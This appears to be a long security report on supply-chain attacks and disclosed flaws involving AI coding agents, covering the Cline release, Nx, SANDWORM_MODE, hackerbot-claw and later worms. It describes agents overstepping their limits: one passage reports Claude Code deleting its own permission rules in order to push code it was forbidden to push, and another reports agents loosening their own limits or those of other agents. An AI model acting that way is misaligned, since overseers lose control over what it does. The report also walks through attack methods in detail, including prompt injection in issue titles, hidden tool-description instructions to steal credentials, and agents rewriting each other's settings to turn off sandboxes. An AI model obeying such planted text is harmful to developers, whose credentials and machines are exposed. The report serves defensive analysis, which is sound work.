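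For the same reason, Cline had to revoke the tokens as well as fix its workflows. On 9 February it replaced the ones for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. With npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one.

An empty list was weak evidence that the token no longer worked. Trying to log in with it would have tested this directly. The anonymous email also gave Cline a specific reason to look again, yet on 11 February the company assured Khan that its old tokens were no longer valid. It corrected this only on 17 February, after the unauthorised release. The audit of past releases could not have revealed the mistake, because whoever had the token had not used it yet.

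Cline had already set up trusted publishing, a stronger method in which a named pipeline gets a short-lived credential for each release, but it had apparently not disabled publishing with ordinary tokens, so the old token still worked. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers this from npm's records, where a nightly version from the pipeline has build provenance and version 2.3.0 has none. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a blog post by a company preparing to sell a security product for coding agents, states that Cline wasn't using such provenance at the time, but the nightly version's record contradicts this.

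### How the attacker got the token

Much of this story comes from public records or Cline's first-hand knowledge. The triage workflow was public, and Cline agrees that it allowed the attack Khan described. npm's records show which account published version 2.3.0, when it did so, and what the package contained. Cline has identified the token as the one it failed to revoke. It is not known how the attacker obtained that token.

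Between 31 January and 3 February, before Khan had published anything, several of Cline's nightly runs failed at a clean-up step that produced no output. Such failures are very rare in normal use, but Khan's open-source demonstration tool causes them when its changes to the step don't work properly. He concluded from this indirect evidence that someone had tampered with the cache, perhaps using his tool. He could not tell whether they had got in through the triage agent, though he considered it the most obvious path. The failures also suggest that the tampering partly failed, so they do not show that any token leaked. When Khan later added the unauthorised release to his timeline, he wrote that the person responsible was "presumably" the one who had exploited the same issue.

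If the attacker took this route, they almost certainly did so before Khan's post. The nightly job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows half an hour after the post appeared. That left a reader very little time to alter the cache and wait for the job to run. The anonymous email of 10 February also suggests that someone already had the token.

Bargury goes further than Khan, claiming high confidence that the account behind the 28 January issue took Cline's credentials and later published version 2.3.0. The archived issue is good evidence that this account attempted the attack. But Bargury dates the theft to the minute the issue was opened, and on Khan's route the tokens could leak only later, when the nightly job ran. He presents no log showing that the triage agent followed the instructions in the issue's title. He also writes that he could not recover the deleted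 scripts that the attacker's package was meant to fetch, although a list in the same report marks one as recovered.

Bargury's working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), are more cautious. They include a table of confidence ratings that the AI agent drafted the day before the report came out. The table lists high confidence that the account opened the issue, but low confidence that it published the release, because there was no direct evidence. An earlier draft listed it as moderately likely that the account belonged to Khan. The agent changed that rating after Khan denied it, so at least some of the ratings depended heavily on one person's public statements.

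Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker "could" do through the triage job, then moves to the failed rotation and the use of the token on 17 February. The AI Incident Database uses similarly cautious wording, describing the exploitation of the triage agent as something that "reportedly" happened.

Other accounts treat the link as settled. The security company Snyk, which discloses a partnership with Cline, writes in *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. This cannot be literally true, because the flaw was gone by then. The actor used a token, and any exploitation of the triage agent had come earlier. The Hacker News describes Khan's route and says "this is exactly what happened", but also says that nobody knows who was behind the release.

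Khan's route is still the best explanation available. It would account for the issue, the odd failures in the nightly job, the email and the working token, and none of these sources offers an alternative. But the public evidence does not show the token leaving the nightly job, or connect the GitHub account to the npm release. Cline may be able to fill some of these gaps from its own logs.

### What reached developers' machines

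The 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0 are close to what the package would get in eight ordinary hours. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to 17 February, which is about 14,000 a day, or 4,650 in eight hours. The 4,000 can include automated builds and repeat installations, and the number of people affected is unknown. grith's title describes the same figure as 4,000 compromised developer machines. Microsoft's threat intelligence team, quoted by The Hacker News, saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the install script worked on at least some machines.

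Developers who got OpenClaw this way had a genuine copy of a popular open-source agent. Likhith still considers it dangerous to install secretly, because it can run commands with broad access to the machine and has a background service that keeps running after a restart. Plate found that the unauthorised release neither installed nor started this service, which fits the advisory's description of the added script as only installing the OpenClaw package. Likhith also mentions a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected versions before 2026.1.29, and the script fetched the latest version in mid-February. Plate judged the impact low and thought the incident was more like a prank than a serious attack.

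The choice of OpenClaw is puzzling because, as a reader of the Linux news site LWN (2026) pointed out, an attacker who can run an install script can presumably install anything, including a program for controlling the machine remotely. A comment from the security researcher Yuval Zacharia, quoted by Snyk, suggests a possible reason. If an attacker can send prompts to an agent on someone's machine, the agent can serve as the remote-control program, and security tools may classify it as ordinary developer software. There is no public evidence that anyone sent instructions to these copies of OpenClaw, and Cline reported no sign that user data had been exposed.

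Official ratings differ as well. The advisory rates the incident's severity "low", while another OSV entry for the same release, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), is titled "Malicious code in cline". Bargury objected that the severity was "as high as it gets". The low rating makes sense for what the script did, but whoever had the token could have run any command, with the user's rights, on every machine that installed the release, which supports Bargury's objection. Advice to users also differed. Plate saw no need for them to replace their credentials, but Snyk recommended replacing any that were accessible on an affected machine.

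If the attacker had also kept a working token for the editor extensions, the consequences could have been much worse, because Cline had recently announced 5 million installations and many editors update extensions automatically. Cline successfully replaced those two tokens on 9 February, which probably limited the damage more than anything else it did, unless the attacker never meant to do more.

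Installing OpenClaw did not by itself escalate privileges on these machines. Escalation would have required OpenClaw to run without the approvals that the user had set for Cline, and according to Plate, the release did not start OpenClaw. Still, trusting Cline did not mean a user had agreed to trust OpenClaw, its developers or its default permissions. Removing Cline would not have removed OpenClaw, so Cline's advisory told users to look for it separately.

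The package manager installed OpenClaw while installing Cline, and no language model on the developer's machine had to decide anything, so it is also slightly misleading to say that one agent installed another. A rule that made Cline ask before running commands would not have stopped this, because Cline did not have to be running. If a model made a decision anywhere in the chain, it was Claude in the triage job, and there is no public log of that decision.

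### How far one case goes

Two findings hold regardless of how the attacker got the token. For seven weeks, the Cline project let strangers influence a job that could reach its releases, although the permissions involved looked narrow. A single unauthorised release was also enough to install a capable agent on other people's machines without their consent.

Neither says how common such arrangements are, although researchers have reported a similar flaw in the pipeline for OpenAI's Codex. The incident also doesn't show how often agents obey planted instructions. Khan tested one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and doesn't say how many attempts he made. A newer model might refuse the same request, but the shared cache and the overly powerful tokens would remain dangerous if anyone found another way to run code in the triage job.

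The incident is weaker evidence that AI agents were the main problem. Khan notes that prompt injection, cache tampering and credential theft were all well-known techniques. Snyk compares the case to a December 2024 attack on the Ultralytics project, in which attackers abused a misconfigured CI trigger to put code into the build pipeline and publish malicious packages, without needing to persuade an agent. Cline's triage agent made this kind of pipeline easier to enter, because a stranger could try to get in by writing a sentence in an issue title. The company later deleted the wrong token and trusted an incomplete list, which could have happened at a project with no agents.

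## Supply-chain attacks that ran or reconfigured victims' coding agents

The unauthorised Cline release put a new agent on developers' machines. In several other attacks between August 2025 and October 2026, malicious software ran the coding agents that developers already had, or changed those agents' configuration. The installer in these cases was usually malware, not an agent. It arrived in a package, an editor extension or a commit, and no model had to decide to let it in. The attacks are therefore poor evidence on whether one agent will install another. They are much better evidence that an agent's configuration is a place from which somebody can take its authority. (An incident in July 2026 was of another kind: OpenAI agents coordinated with each other through a shared package server.)

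Malware on a developer's machine can usually reach secrets without the coding agent, because both normally run under the same account. The agent is still useful to an attacker because users and security tools expect it to read files and run commands, and because the developer will start it again later.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages. Their install script searched the machine for credentials, and also used Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q to search if it found their command-line tools installed. Kurmi (2025), writing for StepSecurity, called this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way.

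In *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner gives the Nx team's account of how the attackers got in. A CI job that checked pull request titles could run part of a title as a command with the repository's rights, even if a stranger had written the title. The attackers used this job to get a GitHub token with write access to the repository. With that token, they started the release job with their own script, which copied Nx's publish token. Khan's route into Cline also led from a stranger's title to a release credential, but it relied on manipulating a model, and the Nx job didn't contain one.

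The install script took GitHub and npm tokens directly. It also started the AI tools with their approval prompts turned off and asked them to list files likely to contain secrets. It then uploaded what it found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

The agents often failed to do what the attackers asked. For *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the cloud security company Wiz examined leaked data from more than a thousand cases. About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because it was restricted by default to the current workspace. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers changed the request at least twice during the attack, and the version that presented the task as penetration testing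 (an authorised mock attack) led to refusals.

The agents delivered data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in the 20,000 files leaked this way. The attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000 secrets and affected over 1,700 users, mostly through its ordinary code.

The agents gave the script no new access to files, but the script overrode the approvals the user relied on by choosing each agent's start-up options. Where Gemini's workspace restriction held, the agent had less access than the script that launched it. A restriction protects the user better if start-up options cannot disable it.

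Members of the Nx community raised the alarm, and the team could tell from the missing build provenance that the releases had not come from its pipeline. People had still been able to install them because npm does not block packages without provenance. Strumpflohner writes that the packages were live for four hours, while Kurmi says just over five. GitHub disabled the public repositories on the morning of 27 August, after about eight hours.

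Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid the next morning. The share fell to about 5% by the evening of 30 August, but only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk. Somebody used leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), last updated on 29 August, counts over 400 affected accounts and 5,500 repositories. Its later analysis raises this to at least 480 accounts and 6,700 repositories. Nx has since adopted trusted publishing, and a maintainer must now approve every release.

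### SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026

The Nx malware had to start the agents itself. Six months later, the SANDWORM_MODE packages left something for the agent to find when the developer next used it. Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes at least 19 npm packages with names very close to those of popular tools. Three imitated Claude Code and one OpenClaw. The packages contained a worm that stole npm and GitHub credentials and used them to add itself to the victim's packages and repositories. It waited two to four days before taking its more noticeable steps on a developer's machine, but took them without delay in CI jobs, which may last only minutes.

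One of those steps added an MCP server to the configuration of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server offered three tools with dull, plausible names. Their descriptions, which the model reads but the user normally doesn't, contained instructions for the agent to collect keys and passwords, pass them to the tool, and not mention this to the user. The server's configuration entry looked just like one the user had made.

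An MCP server of this kind relies more on trust than on permissions. The agent reads files for the worm inside a session the developer started, with whatever approvals the developer has already given. The attempt fails if the model refuses or a permission rule blocks access to the file.

It is unclear whether this part of the attack ever worked. In *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026), an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, Raj found that the server saved the credentials in a hidden folder on the same machine, and found no code that would send them to the attackers. Socket assumes a later step would collect them. Socket also thinks the packages were a pre-release build, because they had a setting for a local test registry, and their routines for wiping the victim's files and rewriting the worm's own code were turned off. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) presents the wiping routine as a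 working fallback, but Socket and Raj found it disabled.

Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication, mainly because they contained large amounts of disguised code. After Socket reported the campaign, npm removed the packages, GitHub removed the attackers' infrastructure, and the hosting company Cloudflare shut down the programs that received stolen data. The worm was also limited because it could not publish to npm from accounts that required two-factor authentication. CrowdStrike's July review gives no number of victims, so the campaign's scale is still measured by the number of packages.

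### hackerbot-claw, February and March 2026

Another attacker later that month may itself have been an agent. The GitHub account hackerbot-claw described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. It looked for CI jobs that ran outsiders' code with a project's own rights, then opened pull requests to exploit them. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, written for StepSecurity, accepts that the attacker was autonomous. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which is safer because the account's description of itself doesn't show how much a person was directing it.

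Their counts differ too:

| | Sharma | Cohen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 21 February to 2 March | 20 to 28 February |
| Projects attacked | At least 7 | 6 |
| Projects where the attacker's code ran | "At least 4" in the opening summary, "at least 6" further down | 3 confirmed |
| Pull requests | At least 12 | 14 |

Sharma's and Cohen's accounts differ partly because they accept different evidence as proof. For the Microsoft and Datadog repositories, Sharma relies on unexplained gaps of about two and a half minutes in the job logs. The gaps are consistent with a program having run, but they don't prove it. Neither repository is among Cohen's three.

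The most serious case was the attack on Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. On 28 February, a CI job that checked Trivy's pull requests ran the attacker's code and exposed a personal access token, a credential that lets its holder act as a GitHub account. Nineteen minutes later the attacker used the token to write to the repository directly. Sharma, citing Aqua Security's disclosure, reports that the attacker then made the repository private, put an empty one in its place, and deleted the releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, all of which the token allowed.

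The attacker used the same credential to upload a suspicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension to OpenVSX. Cohen counts two malicious releases and reports that the extension started five AI coding agents on the user's machine, much as the Nx packages had started three.

The takeover was obvious because the attacker defaced the project's front page with a boast and the repository then disappeared. Aqua Security removed the vulnerable job and the extension release, revoked the token used to publish the extension, and restored the repository. Datadog fixed its own jobs within nine hours of the attack on them.

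Another target, the ambient-code/platform repository, used Claude to review pull requests. hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts. The review job loaded the attacker's version as though the maintainers had written it. It contained instructions to change another file, commit the change, and post a comment approving the pull request. A second attempt presented similar instructions as ordinary review guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised both as prompt injection, refused to follow them, and warned the maintainers not to merge.

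Sharma adds that the job's list of allowed tools would have stopped the agent from changing files even if the injection had worked. But the list did allow comments on pull requests, so only the model's refusal prevented the false approval. Two refusals by one model are too few to show how often such an attack fails. The job also let any GitHub user start an agent that had a token with write access, contrary to Anthropic's guidance.

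### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

Shai-Hulud is a family of npm worms that first spread in 2025. A variant called Mini Shai-Hulud followed in waves from April to August 2026. In the 19 May wave, an attacker took over one maintainer's npm account and pushed malicious versions of about 323 packages, which together had millions of weekly downloads. Carlsen-Phelan describes what the worm did to agents in *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, written for Sonar, which sells code-checking software.

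Like its predecessors, the worm stole credentials when a developer installed an infected package. It also changed the project folder's settings, adding a Claude Code hook that ran at the start of every session and a VS Code task that ran whenever someone opened the folder. Each downloaded what it needed and ran the credential stealer again. The stealer also looked for other projects on the machine and changed their settings the same way.

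Removing the package therefore did not remove the worm. A developer who had never installed the package could also trigger the worm by opening an infected project that someone had shared.

Hooks are more dependable for an attacker than the tool descriptions in SANDWORM_MODE. The harness runs the hook itself before the user has typed anything, so no model can refuse. Carlsen-Phelan reports that the hooks showed no prompt or output. Claude Code's protected paths don't prevent the edit, because a separate program changes the file, not Claude. The hook has no more rights on the machine than the install script had, but it lets the attacker use those rights repeatedly, even after the developer has replaced the stolen credentials.

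Socket, StepSecurity and SafeDep, another security company, published signs of infection within hours. Cleaning up was harder than deleting packages. Carlsen-Phelan tells developers to check the agent and editor settings in every repository, replace their credentials, and look for two background services the worm installed. Blocking install scripts would not have kept the worm out, because it had a second way to run during installation.

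Some releases in these waves also carried valid build provenance. Missing provenance had helped expose the malicious Nx and Cline releases, but a defender who checked only for that would have accepted the releases that had it. A provenance record can be accurate even when the release is malicious, because an attacker may have compromised the pipeline it names.

SANDWORM_MODE wrote to the configuration of five AI tools three months before Mini Shai-Hulud, and Raj pointed out then that the entries would persist from one session to the next. Carlsen-Phelan is therefore wrong to call Mini Shai-Hulud the first supply-chain attack in the wild designed to persist through AI coding agent sessions. It may still be the first worm to have used session hooks to rerun its own credential stealer without needing a model to follow instructions, and it did so on a much larger scale. None of the earlier attacks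 described here used hooks this way, but few people were checking AI tools' configuration files before 2026, so an unnoticed earlier case is quite possible.

In June, a worm called Miasma spread through npm packages and also directly through source repositories, where npm could not remove it. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports 57 malicious npm packages in at least 286 versions, and a parallel attack on source repositories. In five related repositories, an attacker pushed a commit that claimed to update dependencies but changed none. The commit added a malicious program and set Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and the project's test command to start it.

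On 5 June somebody used a contributor's compromised account to push a Miasma commit to one of Microsoft's repositories. GitHub then disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations, according to StepSecurity's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*. The number of infected repositories may be much smaller.

GitHub itself suffered a related theft. According to the security company Sophos, a group called TeamPCP got a malicious VS Code extension onto a GitHub employee's machine, took the access tokens it found there, and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's private internal repositories. GitHub replaced credentials and isolated the affected machines. A coding agent on a developer's machine may well be able to use the tokens saved there too.

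### The GitHub campaigns of October 2026

By the autumn, attackers were using stolen GitHub credentials in bulk. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) describe a campaign that Wiz had tracked since 15 September. They recovered more than 13,500 branches the attackers had planted, from more than 850 compromised accounts. The attackers' tool added a CI workflow to every repository that a stolen token could reach. The workflow wrote the repository's secrets, disguised, into its own log. The tool then downloaded the log and deleted the evidence.

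Gheist reconfigured pipelines rather than coding agents, but much like Planner in the earlier example, it gained authority through permission to edit files. A token that can edit a repository doesn't normally let its holder read the secrets stored there, but anyone who can change the workflow can have a job read them out. These secrets often include credentials for production systems. One later version of the workflow also searched organisations' own CI machines for secrets, including keys for AI providers.

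In July, GitHub had introduced a control that holds suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. It stopped every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked. It doesn't cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves, and the attack succeeded there. In some organisations, the attackers were using cloud credentials within hours. The campaign was still active on 24 October, although about two thirds of the compromised accounts had disappeared from GitHub by then.

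Some of the stolen tokens came from earlier supply-chain attacks, including a compromise of Trivy that McCarthy and Ramati date to March. Others came from malware that collects saved passwords and keys.

The second campaign did target agents. Smith (2026), in *Developer Weekly Briefing*, calls it testmetest and credits the security company JFrog with finding it. The attackers hijacked 42 real repositories and put malicious hooks in the settings of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code. The hooks ran when somebody opened the repository in one of these tools. Their payloads were too large for GitHub's code search to show, which would make the campaign harder to trace. Smith describes both campaigns as still active on 30 October and does not report anything that had stopped testmetest. He also writes that GitHub's approval control applies to first-time contributors. McCarthy and Ramati's account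 is more convincing here, because Gheist acted as the tokens' owners, who were often established contributors to the repositories.

Other campaigns overlapped with these. On 9 October, Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) reported thefts of cloud and AI credentials from source code and commit history. In November, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported research by the security company Aikido on 4,837 compromised accounts that had opened pull requests across 61,764 repositories. A pull request is only an attempt to change a repository, so the 61,764 figure can't be compared with testmetest's 42 hijacked repositories.

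### Who reports these attacks, and what goes unreported

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Sharma's post advertises StepSecurity's network monitor several times. Carlsen-Phelan spends much of his article on Sonar's products, though he admits that one of their checks works only if the agent follows an instruction to use it. Strumpflohner writes for Nx, which was a victim rather than a security vendor but also has a reputation to protect. Many of the basic facts are easy to check because the packages, commits and job logs were public. Headline totals and claims to have found the "first" attack of some kind deserve more suspicion.

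Most of the known attacks were easy to notice. The Nx malware published its victims' secrets and made their computers shut down when they opened a new terminal. hackerbot-claw defaced a famous project. Gheist gave thousands of branches nearly the same name. An attacker who added one entry to one developer's agent settings would be much harder to find.

CrowdStrike engineers examined 14 things the SANDWORM_MODE worm did and looked for ways to detect each one on a customer's machine. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting the customer. Coding agents legitimately run commands, edit configuration files and start other programs, so the worm's activity looked like theirs. The worm also waited several days before acting, so the record of its installation might be gone by the time anything suspicious happened.

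Even victims of the noisy attacks often didn't know they had been attacked. After the Nx compromise, Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data had leaked, and the vast majority said they hadn't known about it. Failed attacks are probably even less visible. Claude's two refusals at ambient-code are known because the job saved a summary of Claude's reasoning where anyone could read it. Most private repositories have no comparable record, so nobody can calculate from these reports how often agents obey planted instructions or how many agents have hostile entries in their settings.

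## Disclosed flaws in developer tools and CI pipelines

Those attacks became known because they had victims. Researchers also look for such weaknesses deliberately by attacking their own machines or their own copies of a project, then telling the vendor and publishing the result. Such a demonstration proves that an attack is possible against one version of a tool in one configuration, but it can't show how often anyone tries the attack on real users or how often it would work.

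### An agent that could loosen its own limits

Rehberger's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a flaw he found in mid-2025. Copilot, running as an agent inside the VS Code editor, could create and change files in the project folder without asking the user, and it saved the changes immediately instead of offering them for review. VS Code kept some of its settings in that folder, including an experimental one that turned off all of Copilot's confirmation prompts. A planted instruction could therefore make Copilot change that setting and then run any command.

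Rehberger put the instruction in a source file and asked Copilot about the file. Copilot then opened the calculator, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could have run harmful code. A version of the instruction written in invisible characters worked several times but was much less reliable, and models often refused to follow it.

Microsoft accepted this as a flaw. Rehberger reported it on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft reproduced it, replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix in August. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation at the time. The fix was incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* collects social media posts about the flaw, including one from November in which a researcher announces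 a way around the fix and a second fix from Microsoft.

An agent can also loosen its own limits without an attacker. *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* is one user's account of a single session in which their rules forbade Claude Code to push code to a remote repository. Claude noticed that the rules also stopped it from asking for permission, removed two of them, pushed to two repositories, and then offered to restore the original settings. Anthropic's list of protected paths addresses this kind of edit.

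Flaws like Copilot's were not unusual in coding agents at the time. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and found 15 security issues. By combining these issues, the researchers ran commands of their choice through five of the agents and extracted files from anywhere on the machine through four, without any action or approval by the user. All eight agents kept instruction files in the project folder, and seven loaded them without notifying the user. The researchers withheld the products' names while they were disclosing the issues to vendors, so readers can't tell which products needed fixing.

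### Two tools that each guard only their own files

While answering Microsoft's questions, Rehberger noticed that developers often run several agents in one project, and that one agent could overwrite another's settings. He demonstrated this attack in September 2025. Willison quotes his description of how one agent "frees" another and sets up "a loop of escalating privilege and control". Rehberger considered the attack practical with the tools and defaults available at the time.

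Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found the weakness still present in Claude Code and Codex on Linux in March 2026. He learned of Rehberger's finding only after he had written up his own. By March, both agents generally refused to rewrite their own settings, though Codex had readily done so two minor versions earlier, which Kaplan had reported to OpenAI. Codex's sandbox also put its settings folder off limits unless the user approved. But each agent would still rewrite the other's settings.

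Kaplan first put the instructions for both agents in a single file, and the agents recognised the attack and refused. They complied when each read only the part about the other agent. Their refusals had depended on seeing the whole plan at once, which an attacker can prevent. The sandbox did not stop the attack either, because the other agent's settings were in the project folder, where a coding agent needs write access.

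Each agent is a confused deputy for the stranger who planted the text. Claude treats Codex's settings as an ordinary project file because it has learned to protect only its own settings, and Codex treats Claude's settings the same way. The edit takes effect the next time the developer starts the second agent, which then runs without the approvals or the sandbox it had before. Kaplan compares this to the start-up scripts of PowerShell, the Windows command shell, where someone with few rights can change the script and wait for the user to open PowerShell as an administrator.

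If an agent can write another agent's settings, its effective authority should also include everything the second agent's harness could be set to permit, even if the current settings don't allow it. On a developer's machine, that is usually everything the account can do.

Kaplan doesn't say how many attempts he made, so his tests show that both agents could do this, but not that they usually would. He also reports no vendor response to the cross-agent flaw. He describes managed settings as the remedy. An administrator stores these outside the project, and no project file can override them. Both products support managed settings, but neither turns on the strict options by default, and the administrator must lock down each agent separately. Claude Code's list of protected paths also helps, but only for the tools someone has added to it.

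### Shared settings that any local user could write

Managed settings work only if ordinary users can't write them, but for a time on Windows they could. *CVE-2026-35603* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026), a report for the security-testing company Cymulate, found that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all loaded machine-wide settings from a shared folder in which any standard user can create files. None of the four secured its own part of the folder at installation or checked who owned the settings file before loading it.

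A standard user could write settings that applied to everyone on the machine, including a command that the tool would run automatically. When an administrator next used the tool, the command ran with the administrator's rights. In Codex, these settings could also turn off the sandbox and the approval prompts.

No model makes a decision in this attack, and no prompt injection is needed. The attacker moves from one account to a more powerful one, which is privilege escalation in the older sense, whereas Kaplan's agents stayed within a single account. The attacker needs an account on the machine, or malware running in one, so the flaw matters most on shared workstations and build servers.

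The vendors' responses to the same design mistake differed widely:

| Tool | Reported | Vendor's response | State in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 5 January 2026 | Anthropic moved the settings to a protected folder, warned affected business customers by email, and assigned a CVE number | Fixed; a retest confirmed it |
| Cursor | 12 January 2026 | No formal verdict after five months | Not fixed |
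| Codex | 16 February 2026 | OpenAI's bug bounty programme reproduced the flaw, then marked the report "Unresolved" | Not fixed, and no date for a fix |
| Gemini CLI | Date not published | Google promised a change to its documentation | Not fixed |

Kalendarov and colleagues report only one CVE number, and it belongs to the one product of the four that no longer has the flaw. Companies often use CVE numbers to find which of their programs need attention, and a search by CVE number would miss the other three.

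### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, began with an incident on a customer's machine. Forever sells a monitoring product for AI agents, which had stopped the customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file, which contains standing instructions that Codex and several other agents read when they start. The file was in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how it had got there.

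*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a text file that looked like ordinary engineering notes, with the harmful part near the end. Forever later ran the file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex added an entry to its own settings that registered a hostile MCP server. Starting this server installed a malicious package outside Codex's control. The file also contained an instruction to start a second Codex session with no approvals and no sandbox. Codex's settings apply to the whole machine, so the server would have started again in later sessions, whatever folder the developer was working in. The worms described earlier got the same persistence with hooks, but they had to be running on the machine already, whereas this attack needed only a text file.

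Forever reports that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator, and Forever ran the real package once. Kaplan had found in March that the default sandbox protected Codex's settings folder, so the success rate may not apply to users who keep it.

For Claude Code, Forever wrote a separate instruction file that tried to redirect the agent's traffic to a server Forever controlled. About half of these tests leaked a login token. Forever concluded that Claude was harder to fool, which may be true, but the two agents received different instructions with different aims. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in any folder without a CLAUDE.md, so a file planted for Codex may now reach Claude Code too.

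Forever also showed how a web page could have delivered the file. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. It is not known whether the real attacker used this method. The attack also requires the user to start an agent in the Downloads folder, which people do to tidy it or to work on a file they just downloaded.

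It is harder to establish how many people do that. Forever states that about half its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but its summary for managers makes the much weaker claim that half of companies have employees who run "these assistants". If its customers are companies, a company may also count toward the first figure because of a single employee.

The file on the customer's machine proves that at least one person has tried this outside a laboratory. Google Cloud describes another real case, a malicious task file for the Cursor editor presented as part of a coding challenge. Security engines missed the file for several days after somebody submitted it to the scanning service VirusTotal. Analysts linked it to a known group of attackers.

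*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports an experiment that gives better evidence of everyday behaviour. Researchers collected 8,265 files that websites publish for AI models to read. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful and offered packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Nobody had set these agents up for a test. But the server could count only installations, not the times an agent read one of the files and left the package alone, so even this experiment can't show how often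 agents that read these files install the packages.

### CI agents that read strangers' text

An outsider can attack a CI pipeline without getting a file onto anyone's machine. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that the security company Aikido found workflows that gave an agent text from outsiders, such as issues and pull requests, while the job held credentials. The agents included Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. At least five Fortune 500 companies had such workflows, which made them vulnerable but doesn't mean that anyone attacked them.

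Google's repository for Gemini CLI was one of the affected projects. Aikido sent Google a working demonstration, and Google fixed the problem within four days. Daelman told CyberScoop that Gemini was "not an isolated case", because the weakness comes from how most models are built. They receive data and instructions as the same kind of text.

By default, Claude Code and Codex require the person who starts a job to have write permission to the repository. This blocks the simplest version of the attack, in which a stranger starts the job. A workflow's author can override the default, as Cline's maintainers did, and a vendor can fairly describe such a workflow as the maintainers' mistake.

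That defence is weaker when the flaw is in the vendor's own component. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a vulnerability in Anthropic's official package for running Claude Code in GitHub jobs. GMO Flatt Security disclosed the flaw in June 2026, and it was rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity. An outsider could steal a job's secrets and push code to any repository that ran the vulnerable workflow.

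The researcher Aonan Guan then got similar results from three vendors' products, according to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. He planted instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments, and one job log shows Claude Code leaking an API key. Anthropic, Google and GitHub each paid him a bounty, but none issued a CVE number or a security advisory. By paying, the vendors acknowledged that his reports had value, but they did not alert projects already running these agents that they might need to change something.

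### The Codex pipeline and the Cline pipeline

OpenAI used Codex to label new issues in Codex's own public repository. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe how they followed a path from this job towards the official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. A scanner from their employer, the security company Depi, had flagged the job, but Depi's customers had assumed the warning was a false alarm.

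The route resembles the one that Khan found at Cline:

| | Cline | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that read strangers' issues | A triage agent with a shell | A labelling agent with a shell, inside a sandbox |
| Who could start it | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Job that trusted the shared cache | The nightly release job | A build-and-test job with more rights than the labelling job |
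| What npm trusted | Anyone with a long-lived publish token | A named pipeline, through trusted publishing |
| Outcome | Somebody published an unauthorised release, possibly by this route | No known tampering with the package |

In both projects, a shared cache reconnected the job that strangers could influence with a more powerful one that the maintainers had kept separate.

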